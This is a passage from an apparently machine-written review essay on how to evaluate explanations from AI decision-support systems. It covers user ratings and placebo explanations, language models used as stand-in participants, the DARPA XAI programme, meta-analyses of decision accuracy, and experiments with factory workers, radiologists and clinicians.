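A designer who ran only the guessing task would have found the two explanations equally informative and chosen the photographs because people liked them. People making decisions liked the ingredient list better, trusted it more and found it more helpful, but it left them worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

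Their explanation is that the guessing task forces people to study the explanation, whereas someone with a decision to make can skip it. A small follow-up is consistent with this. Eleven people did the decision task while thinking aloud, which also makes it hard to skip anything, and eight of them preferred the photographs, as people had in the guessing task. Asking users to think aloud in software tests may therefore change which explanations they prefer, although eleven people are too few to establish much.

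Explanations did improve decisions in this study. People were right 46% of the time without AI, 68% with its answer alone and 74% with an explanation as well. The gain from adding explanations is less certain than the reported *p* = 0.02 suggests, because the calculation appears to treat about 2,000 answers from 84 people as independent, and only 19 of those people were in the group without explanations. The comparison between photographs and ingredients is more reliable, since the same 65 people used both.

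Guessing tasks still have some value despite the study's findings. If an explanation does not help a person predict the model, that person has probably learned little about how the model behaves. But two explanations that did equally well on guessing differed by 15 points on the cases that mattered most, those the AI got wrong.

### Ratings and empty explanations

Asking users is the easiest test, but choosing explanations for high ratings or trust can mean choosing worse ones. In Buçinca and colleagues' study, people rated the less protective explanation more highly. Buçinca and colleagues also cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when misleading explanations hid the bias as when truthful ones revealed it.

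A stricter test of ratings is to give some users an empty explanation, which psychologists call *placebic*. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) did this in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*. Online workers practised on up to ten chess puzzles about two standard tactics, the fork and the pin, then tried up to five test puzzles on their own. When someone made a wrong move in practice, the program recommended the right one. One group got only the recommendation, a second got it with an empty explanation such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third got it with a useful one such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn".

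People who had seen useful explanations scored 0.129 on the test puzzles, on a scale that rewards fewer moves and less time. Those who had seen empty explanations scored 0.102, and those who had seen none scored 0.110. The difference between useful and empty explanations was statistically significant, but the difference between useful explanations and none was not. Ratings of satisfaction and of how well the explanations explained did not differ significantly between the groups, so the questionnaire alone would not have revealed the difference in performance between people who saw useful explanations and people who saw empty ones.

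The chess experiment does not show that almost any explanation makes users more satisfied than none, although Shymanski and colleagues also set out to show this and state it as a finding in their summary. The group without explanations was, if anything, the most satisfied, perhaps because each explanation blurred the rest of the screen and interrupted play. A small earlier study of a nutrition app, which they cite, did find that empty explanations raised trust about as much as real ones, so the effect may exist in some settings.

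The chess results have other limits. Only about 30 people per group filled in the questionnaire, so modest differences in satisfaction could have gone unnoticed. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves and discarded 163 of 371 test attempts as incomplete, too slow or too full of mistakes. The useful explanations described the position on the board rather than the workings of the program. They taught people some chess, which fits Fok and Weld's view that facts about the case help more than facts about the model.

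Confidence ratings are more useful when researchers compare them with the answers. A user who is more confident when right and less confident when wrong knows when to ask for a second opinion, even if the number of right answers stays the same. Digital Health Insights, a trade publication, describes a study in which explanations written by a language model improved the match between physicians' confidence and their correctness, though not necessarily their accuracy. In the Feedzai audit, by contrast, average confidence rose while accuracy did not, so the audit warns of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. The warning is reasonable, but higher confidence does not by itself show that users deferred to wrong advice more often.

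### What health workers say they want

Much of the published support for explanations in medicine consists of people saying that they would like them. *How Can Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Trust and Transparency in Medical Diagnosis* (2026) reports a survey of 30 medical students, just over half of them in their pre-clinical years. They tended to agree with statements such as "I trust AI more with explanations". Almost anyone would agree that they prefer to be given reasons, and these students were stating an expectation, because they had not used a working system with explanations.

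Interviews about a real prototype are more informative, but the answers depend on how the interviewer asks the questions. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), a moderator asked whether the explanations had helped to improve trust, and the participant answered "Yes". Another participant expressed complete trust in the system and could not think of any harm it might cause. A researcher counting expressions of trust would record that as a success, but a hospital manager would probably want to check that participant's schedules.

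Researchers who study trust often find that other factors matter more than explanations. For *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez interviewed six healthcare professionals and collected 41 questionnaires. Respondents ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as factors in whether they trust a system. They still wanted explanations, and they trusted AI more for administrative work than for clinical decisions.

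Patients may see it similarly. Wighton (2026), in *Medical AI*, reports a survey experiment in which 3,000 American adults judged descriptions of medical visits involving AI. The AI's performance was more strongly associated with trust than any other feature that varied between descriptions. The presence of a clinician, governance arrangements and representative training data were also associated with greater trust.

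Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians cared less about how a system worked than about what to do with its output, whether it was relevant to the patient, and how it fitted into their work. They valued a system for telling them something new, while the experts tended to offer technical characteristics and performance figures. Clinicians also said they had little legal or organisational support for dealing with errors or uncertain outputs, a problem that a better explanation would not fix.

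Apart from the survey of American adults, these studies are small, and findings from eight Dutch clinicians may not hold for clinicians elsewhere. Ratings and interviews are still good evidence of things only users can report, such as whether they are willing to use a system, what puts them off, and what information they are missing. For example, one participant in the nurse-scheduling study wanted to know why the system predicted more staff absences on 16 March, which is specific enough for a developer to act on. Willingness matters too, because a system can't improve anything if everyone ignores it, but it doesn't show whether people use the system with good judgment or rely on it too much.

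### Language models in place of users

Language models can answer thousands of test questions overnight, which makes them tempting substitutes for human participants. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) tested this idea in November 2026 by running 14 models through versions of five earlier human experiments. It checked whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as the human results had.

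They looked at order because a model can be wrong about the size of every effect and still get the ranking right. They compare this to using two badly adjusted thermometers, one reading three degrees too high and the other two. The thermometers will still show which of two rooms is warmer if the rooms differ by more than one degree. Similarly, a model will rank two explanations correctly if its errors on them differ by less than their real effects do.

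Kenny and colleagues measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

| Earlier experiment | What was compared | Average correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Film recommendations | Stated interest in seeing the film | 0.76 |
| Learning a rule from examples | Accuracy on new cases | 0.71 |
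| Judging people's incomes | Accuracy | 0.67 |
| Improving a diabetes model | Accuracy of the retrained model | 0.57 |
| Advice to rejected loan applicants | Willingness to follow the advice | 0.51 |

The overall average was 0.65, and individual models ranged from 0.31 to 0.88. The overall average is clearly above zero, the average expected from random ranking, but three of the five experiments ranked only three conditions. With three conditions, a random ranking would score at least 0.5 half the time, because three of the six possible orders have a correlation of 0.5 or more with the human order. Newer models were not always better. Claude 4.8 Opus matched the human order perfectly on learning and on incomes but scored −0.5 on the diabetes task.

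The income experiment is the closest to the decisions that matter here, but it cannot isolate the effect of explanations because, as Kenny and colleagues point out, its control condition had no AI advice. They also left a second reliance task, guessing professions from short biographies, out of their main results. The models did so well on that task unaided that advice could improve their performance only slightly.

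Language models are less reliable stand-ins for users when explanations differ only slightly, as the thermometer argument implies. Across 26 pairs of conditions, more of the models ranked the two conditions in the same order as people did when the human difference was larger. This limits their usefulness, because the average effect of explanations is small, and the models are best at finding differences that a modest human experiment would also find easily. Kenny and colleagues recommend using them to complement user testing, not to replace it.

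*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, May 2026) used only language models as judges. The system being explained was a forecaster of a household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned its SHAP scores into short narrative explanations, and the same two models acted as readers, making 2,730 judgments across five tasks. In earlier work, explanations of this kind had received quality ratings of 4.0 to 4.8 out of 5.

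Those ratings did not come with better judgments. In one task, readers estimated how far off a forecast was by choosing one of four ranges. They were right 41.7% of the time with the SHAP scores and the forecaster's error statistics, and 39.2% of the time when the narrative was added. A version of the task included a placebo, a narrative written about a different week. Readers were right 45.0% of the time with no narrative, 47.9% with the real one and 45.8% with the placebo, and none of these differences was significant. Their confidence was slightly higher with either kind of narrative than with none, though the increase for the placebo narrowly missed significance.

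Lukassen and colleagues corrupted the record of previous weeks so that winter consumption looked too low and summer consumption too high, then asked the readers whether each forecast was reliable. Readers without a narrative spotted 30% of the bad forecasts, and readers with one spotted 15%. The narratives had given plausible explanations for forecasts based on the corrupted data. They did no harm on normal data, so a developer who tested only typical weeks would not have noticed the problem.

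It is hard to know how far this applies to people, because Lukassen and colleagues did not compare their simulated readers with human ones. They suspect that people would be misled even more, since people are easily impressed by fluent prose. That may be right about the corrupted data, but on the ordinary tasks people might benefit more than the simulated readers did. A language model can read a list of SHAP scores without difficulty, so a prose version adds little for it, while someone who finds the scores baffling might gain more. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a worthwhile benefit. In a task that tested whether readers learned from earlier examples with narratives, accuracy was 40.5% with them and 36.4% without, and the interval around that difference was very wide.

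Kenny and colleagues' results suggest that using a simulated reader is a reasonable way to discover that a narrative might hide corrupted data, because the drop from 30% to 15% is large and the problem is easy to recreate with people. They also suggest that it is a poor way to establish that narratives make no difference on normal data, since results from models and people are most likely to differ when effects are small.

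### What a substitute can rule out

A bad result on a substitute measure can be enough to reject an explanation if the explanation's purpose depends on what the measure captures. An auditor who wants to know whether a model relies on race needs an accurate account of the model, so an attribution that fails the deletion test is no use to them. A failed fidelity test matters less for someone making decisions, because an explanation can help them without describing the model accurately. Highlighting random words helped people spot fake reviews, even though the highlights gave no information about the classifier. Failing the test would still rule out the claim that the explanation helps by showing how the model works.

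Tests of understanding and tests with placebos can give grounds to reject specific claims in the same way. If an explanation doesn't help people predict the model's output, it hasn't taught them how the model behaves. If people rate an empty explanation the same as a real one, their ratings are not evidence for the value of the real one's content. A poor rating alone is a weaker reason to reject an explanation. In the Feedzai audit, people were about as accurate with the version they found most confusing as with the other versions. Language models can help choose which of several very different explanations to test on people first, with some risk of discarding a good one.

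A good result on one of these measures is evidence only of what was measured, which is sometimes the goal. For example, if a bank wants rejected applicants to try to improve their finances, their stated willingness to follow its advice is relevant, although what they later do is better evidence. If the goal is better decisions, none of these measures can yet show that an explanation works without a direct test of the decisions.

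To validate a substitute, researchers would have to measure how much each of several explanations improves decisions on the same task, and show that the substitute ranks them in the same order. They would then need to repeat this with explanations that played no part in choosing the substitute. The Feedzai audit came closest, but its eight explanations did not differ detectably in their effect on accuracy, so it could not test whether a score predicts such differences. A proper test needs at least one explanation already known to improve decisions on the task, and finding one requires the kind of experiment the substitute is meant to replace.

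## Controlled experiments with recruited participants

The direct way to measure the effect of explanations is to have people make decisions, show explanations to some of them at random, and compare the results. DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, funded a large early set of such experiments through its explainable AI programme. It planned the programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to a retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021), *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*.

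### The DARPA programme

Eleven teams built explainable systems for two kinds of user: analysts who search through video, images and text, and operators who direct autonomous vehicles. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, a progress report from 2019, wrote that an automatic measure of explainability would be convenient, but that the real test is how much explanations help people. They listed five things to measure:

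- *satisfaction*, from users' ratings of how clear and useful the explanation is
- *mental model*, including whether users can predict what the system will do
- *task performance*, or whether the explanation improves users' decisions
- *trust*, or whether users know when to rely on the system
- *correctability*, or whether users can find and fix the system's errors, which DARPA treated as extra credit.

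The plan had four conditions. Users would work with the new system giving full explanations, partial explanations or none, or with a standard system that had no explanations. Comparing the new system with its explanations on and off isolates their effect. A comparison with the standard system doesn't isolate it, because the teams were building new models as well as new explanations, and a better model would improve decisions by itself.

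Randomly assigning participants to see explanations or not makes the comparison fair. If people chose for themselves, the most careful ones might choose to see explanations, and their care would look like an effect of the explanations. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in skill, patience and traits that nobody thought to measure. If both groups also see the same cases and predictions, any difference in their accuracy comes from either the explanations or chance, and a statistical test shows how large a difference chance could plausibly produce. The result applies only to that explanation, that task and people like the participants.

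About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies, 10,800 of them unsupervised, for example through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk. Turek's slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, report that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. They also report that explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need them, and that the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. The finding about task difficulty fits the theoretical point that people who already decide well have little to gain.

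One of the programme's studies shows that an explanation's success on one measure does not establish its success on another. In that study, radiologists saw example cases that explained how a program detected a collapsed lung. They became better at predicting the program's answer than at telling whether the patient had the condition.

The slides give no effect sizes, so they can't show how much or how often explanations helped. Turek also lists the lesson that explanations help more when the AI is wrong, but a large experiment from outside the programme found nearly the opposite.

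### An AI about as good as its users

In the eight earlier studies that Bansal and colleagues tabulated, the AI was more accurate than the people it was helping, so people would have become more accurate just by always agreeing with it. Bansal and colleagues therefore designed an experiment in which always agreeing with the AI would improve people's accuracy very little.

The researchers used three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. In pilot studies, people working alone got 87% of the beer reviews, 85% of the book reviews and 67% of the LSAT questions right. The researchers then chose cases on which the AI scored about the same, 84% on both kinds of review and 65% on the LSAT.

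About 100 people in each condition worked on 50 reviews or 20 LSAT questions. After every answer, they learned whether they were right, and they earned money for each correct one. On the reviews, they also got a bonus for scoring over 90%, a score they couldn't reach by copying an AI that was right 84% of the time.

The comparison group saw the AI's prediction and its confidence, which people could already use to judge when to doubt it, so the explanations had to provide a benefit beyond that. For reviews, one version of the explanations highlighted only the influential words that supported the AI's answer, and another also highlighted words against it. A third, "adaptive" version showed the opposing words only when the AI's confidence was low. For the LSAT, the explanations were short written arguments based on a test-preparation book.

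On beer reviews, people alone scored 82% in the main experiment and the AI alone scored 84%. People who saw the AI's prediction and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw the supporting words scored 88%. In the other two tasks, every team again scored higher than both people alone and the AI alone, and no explanation significantly improved on showing just the prediction and confidence. Highlights chosen by a person did no better than the AI's own.

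On beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Explanations often increase blind agreement in this way, but not always. On book reviews, explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5% on the cases the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on book reviews were easy to spot, so participants soon learned to be suspicious.

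Few participants seem to have used the explanations to check the AI. When the researchers sorted people's descriptions of how they worked, 42% of those with explanations mentioned using them, but only 5% described using them to validate the AI's reasoning. More people said the highlights helped them read faster, a possible benefit that comparing accuracy doesn't measure.

This experiment was a turning point because it distinguished between getting people to agree with an AI that outperforms them and helping them tell good advice from bad. Earlier studies had not separated these two effects.

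### The average across experiments

A single experiment may have used an explanation that happened to work badly, or an unsuitable task. A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from 27 articles, all of which used classification tasks such as deciding whether a review is fake. After an initial screening, Haag had 235 reports of experiments that measured people's performance, and rejected 82 of them because they had no control group.

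A gain of two percentage points can be large on one experiment's task and trivial on another's. Haag therefore used the standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, about two-thirds of people score within 10 points of the average. A standardised difference of 0.52 is then 5.2 points of accuracy, and a difference of 0.09 is 0.9 points.

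| Comparison | Standardised difference | 95% interval | Points of accuracy in the example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explained AI against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 5.2 |
| Explained AI against AI-only support | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 0.9 |
| The same, studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 | 0.5 |
| The same, studies with some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 | 1.1 |
| The same, studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 | 2.8 |

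Another way to read these numbers is as the chance that a randomly chosen person with explanations scored higher than a randomly chosen person without them. If explanations made no difference, that chance would be 50%. If scores follow a bell curve, it is about 64% for a difference of 0.52 and between 52% and 53% for a difference of 0.09.

The two averages come from overlapping but different sets of experiments, so the difference between them should not be treated as the exact effect of the prediction. But the difference is so large that most of the benefit of explained AI must come from the AI's prediction.

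Even the 0.09 average may be too high. Haag rated each study with a standard checklist from medical research, which covers, for instance, whether the assignment was really random and whether the researchers dropped participants afterwards. Seventeen studies had a low risk of bias, twelve raised some concerns, and four had a high risk. Riskier studies reported larger gains. The low-risk studies averaged 0.05, which chance could easily explain (*p* = 0.38). Leaving out the four high-risk studies reduces the overall average to 0.07, with an interval that includes zero.

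Haag still counted a study as low-risk if its only fault was the lack of a plan published in advance, so some low-risk studies may have reported their best results selectively. The article also calls the effect in the middle group statistically significant, with *p* = 0.02, but the interval in its own table includes zero, so at least one of the two figures is wrong. This doesn't affect the difference between the low-risk and high-risk studies.

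A non-significant result doesn't prove that explanations have no effect. In the example, the interval runs from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 1.4 points. A gain of that size would be worth having for a retailer that reviews a million payments a year, but a large average gain is very unlikely given the experiments.

An average can also hide differences between explanations that work well and others that do harm. In the comparison with AI-only support, chance could not account for about half of the variation between results. Most of this extra variation came from five unusual results. When Haag removed them, the average hardly changed, at 0.10, and the remaining results agreed fairly well. Most experiments are therefore consistent with a small effect.

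The type of explanation didn't account for the differences. The average was 0.11 for feature attribution, 0.07 for similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and the gaps between them could be due to chance. Haag suspects that the differences depend on how well an explanation suits the task. That is plausible, but the meta-analysis didn't test it.

Explanations can also seem helpful while making decisions worse. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes an experiment on matching conference submissions with suitable reviewers. Most participants who saw highlights from common explanation methods thought the highlights helped, yet they made significantly worse decisions.

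### Explanations with feedback

In most experiments, participants are never told whether they were right. This could matter a great deal, because people who see the correct answer after each case can learn what the AI's explanations look like when it is wrong. Without that feedback, they can only go by whether an explanation sounds convincing.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, looked for signs of this in an existing meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). The meta-analysis covered 74 studies and found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Explanations did not change these results.

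Unlike Haag, Vaccaro and colleagues compared the team of person and AI with whichever of the two performed better alone, so their results measure complementary performance rather than the effect of explanations. A team can score zero on this scale even if explanations improved its decisions.

Berger and colleagues sorted the 370 results from the 74 studies by whether participants had explanations and whether they had outcome feedback. The table shows Hedges' *g*, a standardised mean difference corrected for small samples. A positive number means the person and the AI did better together than either did alone. Each 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the statistical model is right.

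| | No outcome feedback | Outcome feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI with explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
| AI without explanations | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) |

Among teams given explanations, those that also got feedback did better by an estimated 0.60 (interval 0 to 0.94). Without explanations, feedback made little difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help a team beat its better member only if feedback lets people learn how reliable the AI is.

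These 74 studies don't establish that feedback caused the pattern, because none of them randomly gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others. The comparison is between studies with different tasks, models and participants, so anything else the feedback studies had in common could have produced the pattern. Berger and colleagues added other study characteristics to the analysis one at a time, and the direction of the results stayed the same. With so few studies, this can't rule out several differences acting together.

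The positive figure of 0.30 is also uncertain, because its interval includes zero and it rests on only 24 results. Berger and colleagues list only five publications that had both feedback and explanations, and two of them are the experiments by Alufaisan and colleagues and by Bansal and colleagues. In both experiments, people with explanations did no better than people given the AI's prediction alone or its prediction and confidence. Bansal and colleagues had also chosen cases on which the AI was no better than people, which makes it easier for a team to outperform both the AI alone and people alone. Their teams had feedback and explanations and performed well, but not because of the explanations.

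Feedback remains a promising idea and is easy to test. An experiment could randomly assign people to four groups, with or without explanations and with or without feedback. If Berger and colleagues are right, explanations will improve accuracy more in the groups with feedback.

### Explanations in prose

Most of the experiments in these meta-analyses used highlights, charts or examples as explanations. Language models can now write a fluent explanation for any prediction, which might be easier to use or might only be more persuasive.

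Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this with 320 online participants. Each person used a short table of facts to judge either whether someone's income was above a threshold or whether a student had passed a course. GPT-4o's predictions were right about 70% of the time. A quarter of the participants saw only its prediction. The others also saw an explanation it had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The text appeared word by word to discourage skipping, and everyone learned the correct answer after each case.

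The explanations didn't significantly change accuracy, whatever their style (*p* = 0.44), but they made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Marusich and colleagues had predicted that the more persuasive explanations would reduce accuracy, but found no clear sign of this. In an unplanned analysis, the more persuasive explanations seemed to slow people down and make them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

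These participants had both explanations and feedback, so the lack of improvement is weak evidence against Berger and colleagues' idea. It is weak because 20 test cases leave little time to learn and the groups were small for this purpose, with 80 people for each kind of explanation across the two tasks. A comparison between two groups of 80 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations, five times Haag's average, so the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit or harm.

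Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Persuasion Paradox*, found that prose explanations helped greatly on one task and hardly at all on another. The participants were university students in technical subjects. Some solved visual puzzles, working out the missing panel in a grid of shapes, and others answered LSAT questions. Each group had 20 people, and each person had ten problems. The AI was right on six of the ten.

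| What people saw | Visual puzzles, correct | LSAT questions, correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 24.6% | not tested |
| Prediction only | 53.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction and the probability of each answer | 60.5% | 47.0% |
| Prediction and a heatmap | 55.0% | not tested |
| Prediction and an expert's explanation | not tested | 55.5% |
| Prediction and a language model's explanation | 57.0% | 72.5% |

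On the puzzles, showing people the AI's prediction more than doubled their accuracy, and showing anything else with it made no significant further difference. On the LSAT, the language model's explanations raised accuracy by 24 points over the prediction alone, to well above the AI's own 60%. People with these explanations accepted more of the AI's right answers (89.2% compared with 62.5%) and found the correct answer more often when the AI was wrong (47.5% compared with 27.5%). If the explanations had only made people more compliant, people would have found the correct answer less often when the AI was wrong.

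This result is one of the most encouraging in the field, but it needs to be replicated. The study had 20 people per group, so the size of the gain is very uncertain, and all of them answered the same ten questions. Bansal and colleagues tested about 100 people per group on LSAT questions and found no gain from expert explanations over showing the AI's confidence. The language model's explanations may have been more useful than Bansal's, which were condensed from a book, or Cohen's students may have read them more carefully. A reader can also check an explanation of an LSAT answer against the question, which would fit Fok and Weld's theory that verification is what matters.

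The paper's claim about visual puzzles changed between versions. The first version reported that people shown a language model's explanation corrected only 16.2% of the AI's errors, while people shown probabilities corrected 37.5%. It concluded that fluent explanations "substantially suppress" people's ability to recover from the AI's mistakes, and called the differences in recovery highly significant. But for both the puzzles and the LSAT, the test statistic for recovery was identical to the one for overall accuracy, which suggests a copying error. Each puzzle percentage is also based on only 80 answers, from 20 people who each saw four AI errors.

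In the revised version, retitled *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, the differences in recovery on the visual puzzles are no longer significant, and Cohen and colleagues conclude that no form of support was consistently best. They also note that the two tasks used different models and different kinds of explanation, so the different results may not be due to the contrast between shapes and words. Citing the first version as evidence that prose explanations hide errors therefore means relying on a result the researchers have since softened.

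Cohen and colleagues had 27 students answer each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's prediction, and after seeing an explanation. Accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after the prediction, and 48.8% after the explanation. Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.66, 3.61, and 3.81, in the same order. The explanations seem to have made the students more confident without making them more accurate. But the explanation always came last, and no group reconsidered its answers without one, so some of the added confidence might have come from reconsidering the puzzle.

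### Would trained users gain more?

Defenders of explanations can fairly object that twenty minutes is too short to learn an unfamiliar tool. In the 74 studies that Berger and colleagues re-analysed, the median number of cases per participant was 30, and 332 of the 370 results came from a single session. All 370 came from artificial settings rather than routine work. Only three of the studies with feedback examined how people's use of the AI changed during the study. If an explanation confused people at first and helped them later, an average over the whole session would hide that change. Turek likewise warns in the slides that measurements can change over time.

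Knowledge of the subject could matter, as well as practice. A radiologist who sees that a model based its diagnosis on a particular patch of an X-ray can often tell whether the patch is relevant, which an online worker can't. Haag's meta-analysis also excluded experiments in which explanations came after a decision, as a lesson for the next one. If explanations work mainly by teaching, those experiments are the most likely to show it.

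But in some ways, short experiments also overstate how much explanations help. Participants have nothing else to do, and many are paid for accuracy, while an analyst with a queue of payments to review may stop reading explanations after the first week. Bansal et al. and Marusich et al. gave participants feedback within seconds, whereas a fraud analyst may wait weeks to learn that a payment was fraudulent and may never learn that a rejected customer was honest. Beginners also tend to have more room to improve than experts, who may already know what the explanation contains.

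Training would also help people who see only predictions, because after a month with the same model they too would know which kinds of case it gets wrong. In the three studies for which Berger and colleagues had data on each case, people learned to follow the better-performing AI when they had informative signals. Training would increase the effect of explanations only if people who see them learned faster than people who don't, or learned something the others never do. The short experiments can't rule this out, but an experiment that trains only the group with explanations couldn't show it either.

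## Experiments with professionals on tasks from their own work

Experiments on professional work have found some large gains from explanations and several effects close to zero. In one experiment, clinicians did best without an explanation. Explanations might still help professionals more than they help online workers.

### Heatmaps for circuit boards and chest X-rays

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports the strongest positive results, from one experiment with factory workers and another with radiologists. In both, the researchers randomly gave some participants an AI's score from 0 to 100 and others the same score with a heatmap, so the difference between the groups is the effect of the heatmap.

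In the first experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of which had a defect such as a missing component. The workers had an average of 13.8 years' experience. A score below 90 from the AI indicated a possible defect, and the heatmap marked where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one. Each worker also had a picture of a faultless board. In the second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed lesions.

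Senoner and colleagues used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of defective boards that a worker rejects and the share of good boards that the worker approves. They used it because a worker who approved every board would be right 86% of the time, but would score only 50% on balanced accuracy.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factory: balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
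| Factory: defects found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Factory: right advice accepted | 93.5% | 98.6% | |
| Factory: wrong advice overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | |
| Radiology: balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| Radiology: lesions found | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |
| Radiology: right advice accepted | 72.4% | 82.1% | |
| Radiology: wrong advice overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% | |

The heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points in the factory and 4.7 in radiology, without slowing anyone down. The standard errors imply 95% intervals of roughly 3 to 12 points for the factory and 1 to 8 for radiology. The standardised gains are about 1.0 and 0.5, far above the average of 0.09 that Haag found across experiments.

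In the factory, heatmaps helped workers both to accept right advice and to overrule wrong advice. The finding about wrong advice rests on very few images, because the AI's accuracy figures imply that it was wrong about only five of the 200 boards. The radiologists' AI was also wrong on just five images. Radiologists with heatmaps accepted more of its right advice but overruled slightly less of its wrong advice, so the heatmaps seem to have made them more compliant. Radiologists with and without heatmaps found the same share of lesions, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms, which fell from about 32% to about 23% of the healthy X-rays.

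Heatmaps suit this kind of inspection because searching for a defect takes much longer than checking a suspected one. A factory worker has about ten seconds to find one missing component anywhere on a board. The heatmap shows where to look, and the worker can see at once whether something is wrong there by comparing it with the picture of a faultless board. Fok and Weld give the similar example of a maze, where following a drawn path is much easier than finding one.

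Senoner and colleagues found that heatmaps raised the balanced accuracy of factory staff by 7.7 points. When online workers did the same task, heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, so professional knowledge seems to have contributed little to the gain.

A simpler explanation for part of the effect is that the heatmaps convinced people the AI was good. Nobody had told the participants how accurate it was, and factory workers who saw only the score did 7 points worse than the AI alone, a gap they could have closed by always following the AI. In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake reviews, stating the classifier's accuracy helped about as much as explaining its predictions. A third group in the factory, given the score and the AI's accuracy but no heatmap, would have shown whether the same was true there.

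### A deliberately biased model

In the factory and radiology experiments, the AI was usually right. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from an AI that is systematically wrong. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

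All participants judged two cases without AI, with an average accuracy of 73.0%. They then judged six cases with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. A random half also saw explanations based on the X-ray image. The table gives the change from the 73.0% baseline, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
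| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Adding the explanation raised accuracy by 1.5 points with the standard model. With the biased model, it recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 lost points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that explanations "did not mitigate this harmful effect". That is slightly too definite, because the interval includes a worthwhile recovery. But clinicians who saw the biased model's explanations were still clearly less accurate than they had been without AI, so the explanations were not an adequate safeguard.

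Senoner and colleagues mention an earlier gain of 1.5 points, apparently this one, and suggest it was small because participants also saw biased explanations and lost trust in the AI. If so, their own larger gains may depend on users rarely seeing a bad explanation, which is hard to guarantee in daily use.

Explanations of an AI's skin diagnoses helped lay people more than physicians. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 153 primary care physicians and 623 lay people diagnosed skin conditions with AI help. The explanations were similar images, heatmaps or text from a language model. According to HospiMedica International's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), which reports the published version, every kind of explanation made lay people more accurate,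 largely because they deferred to the AI. Physicians were better at resisting wrong advice, and did best when they saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence.

### Doses and survival estimates

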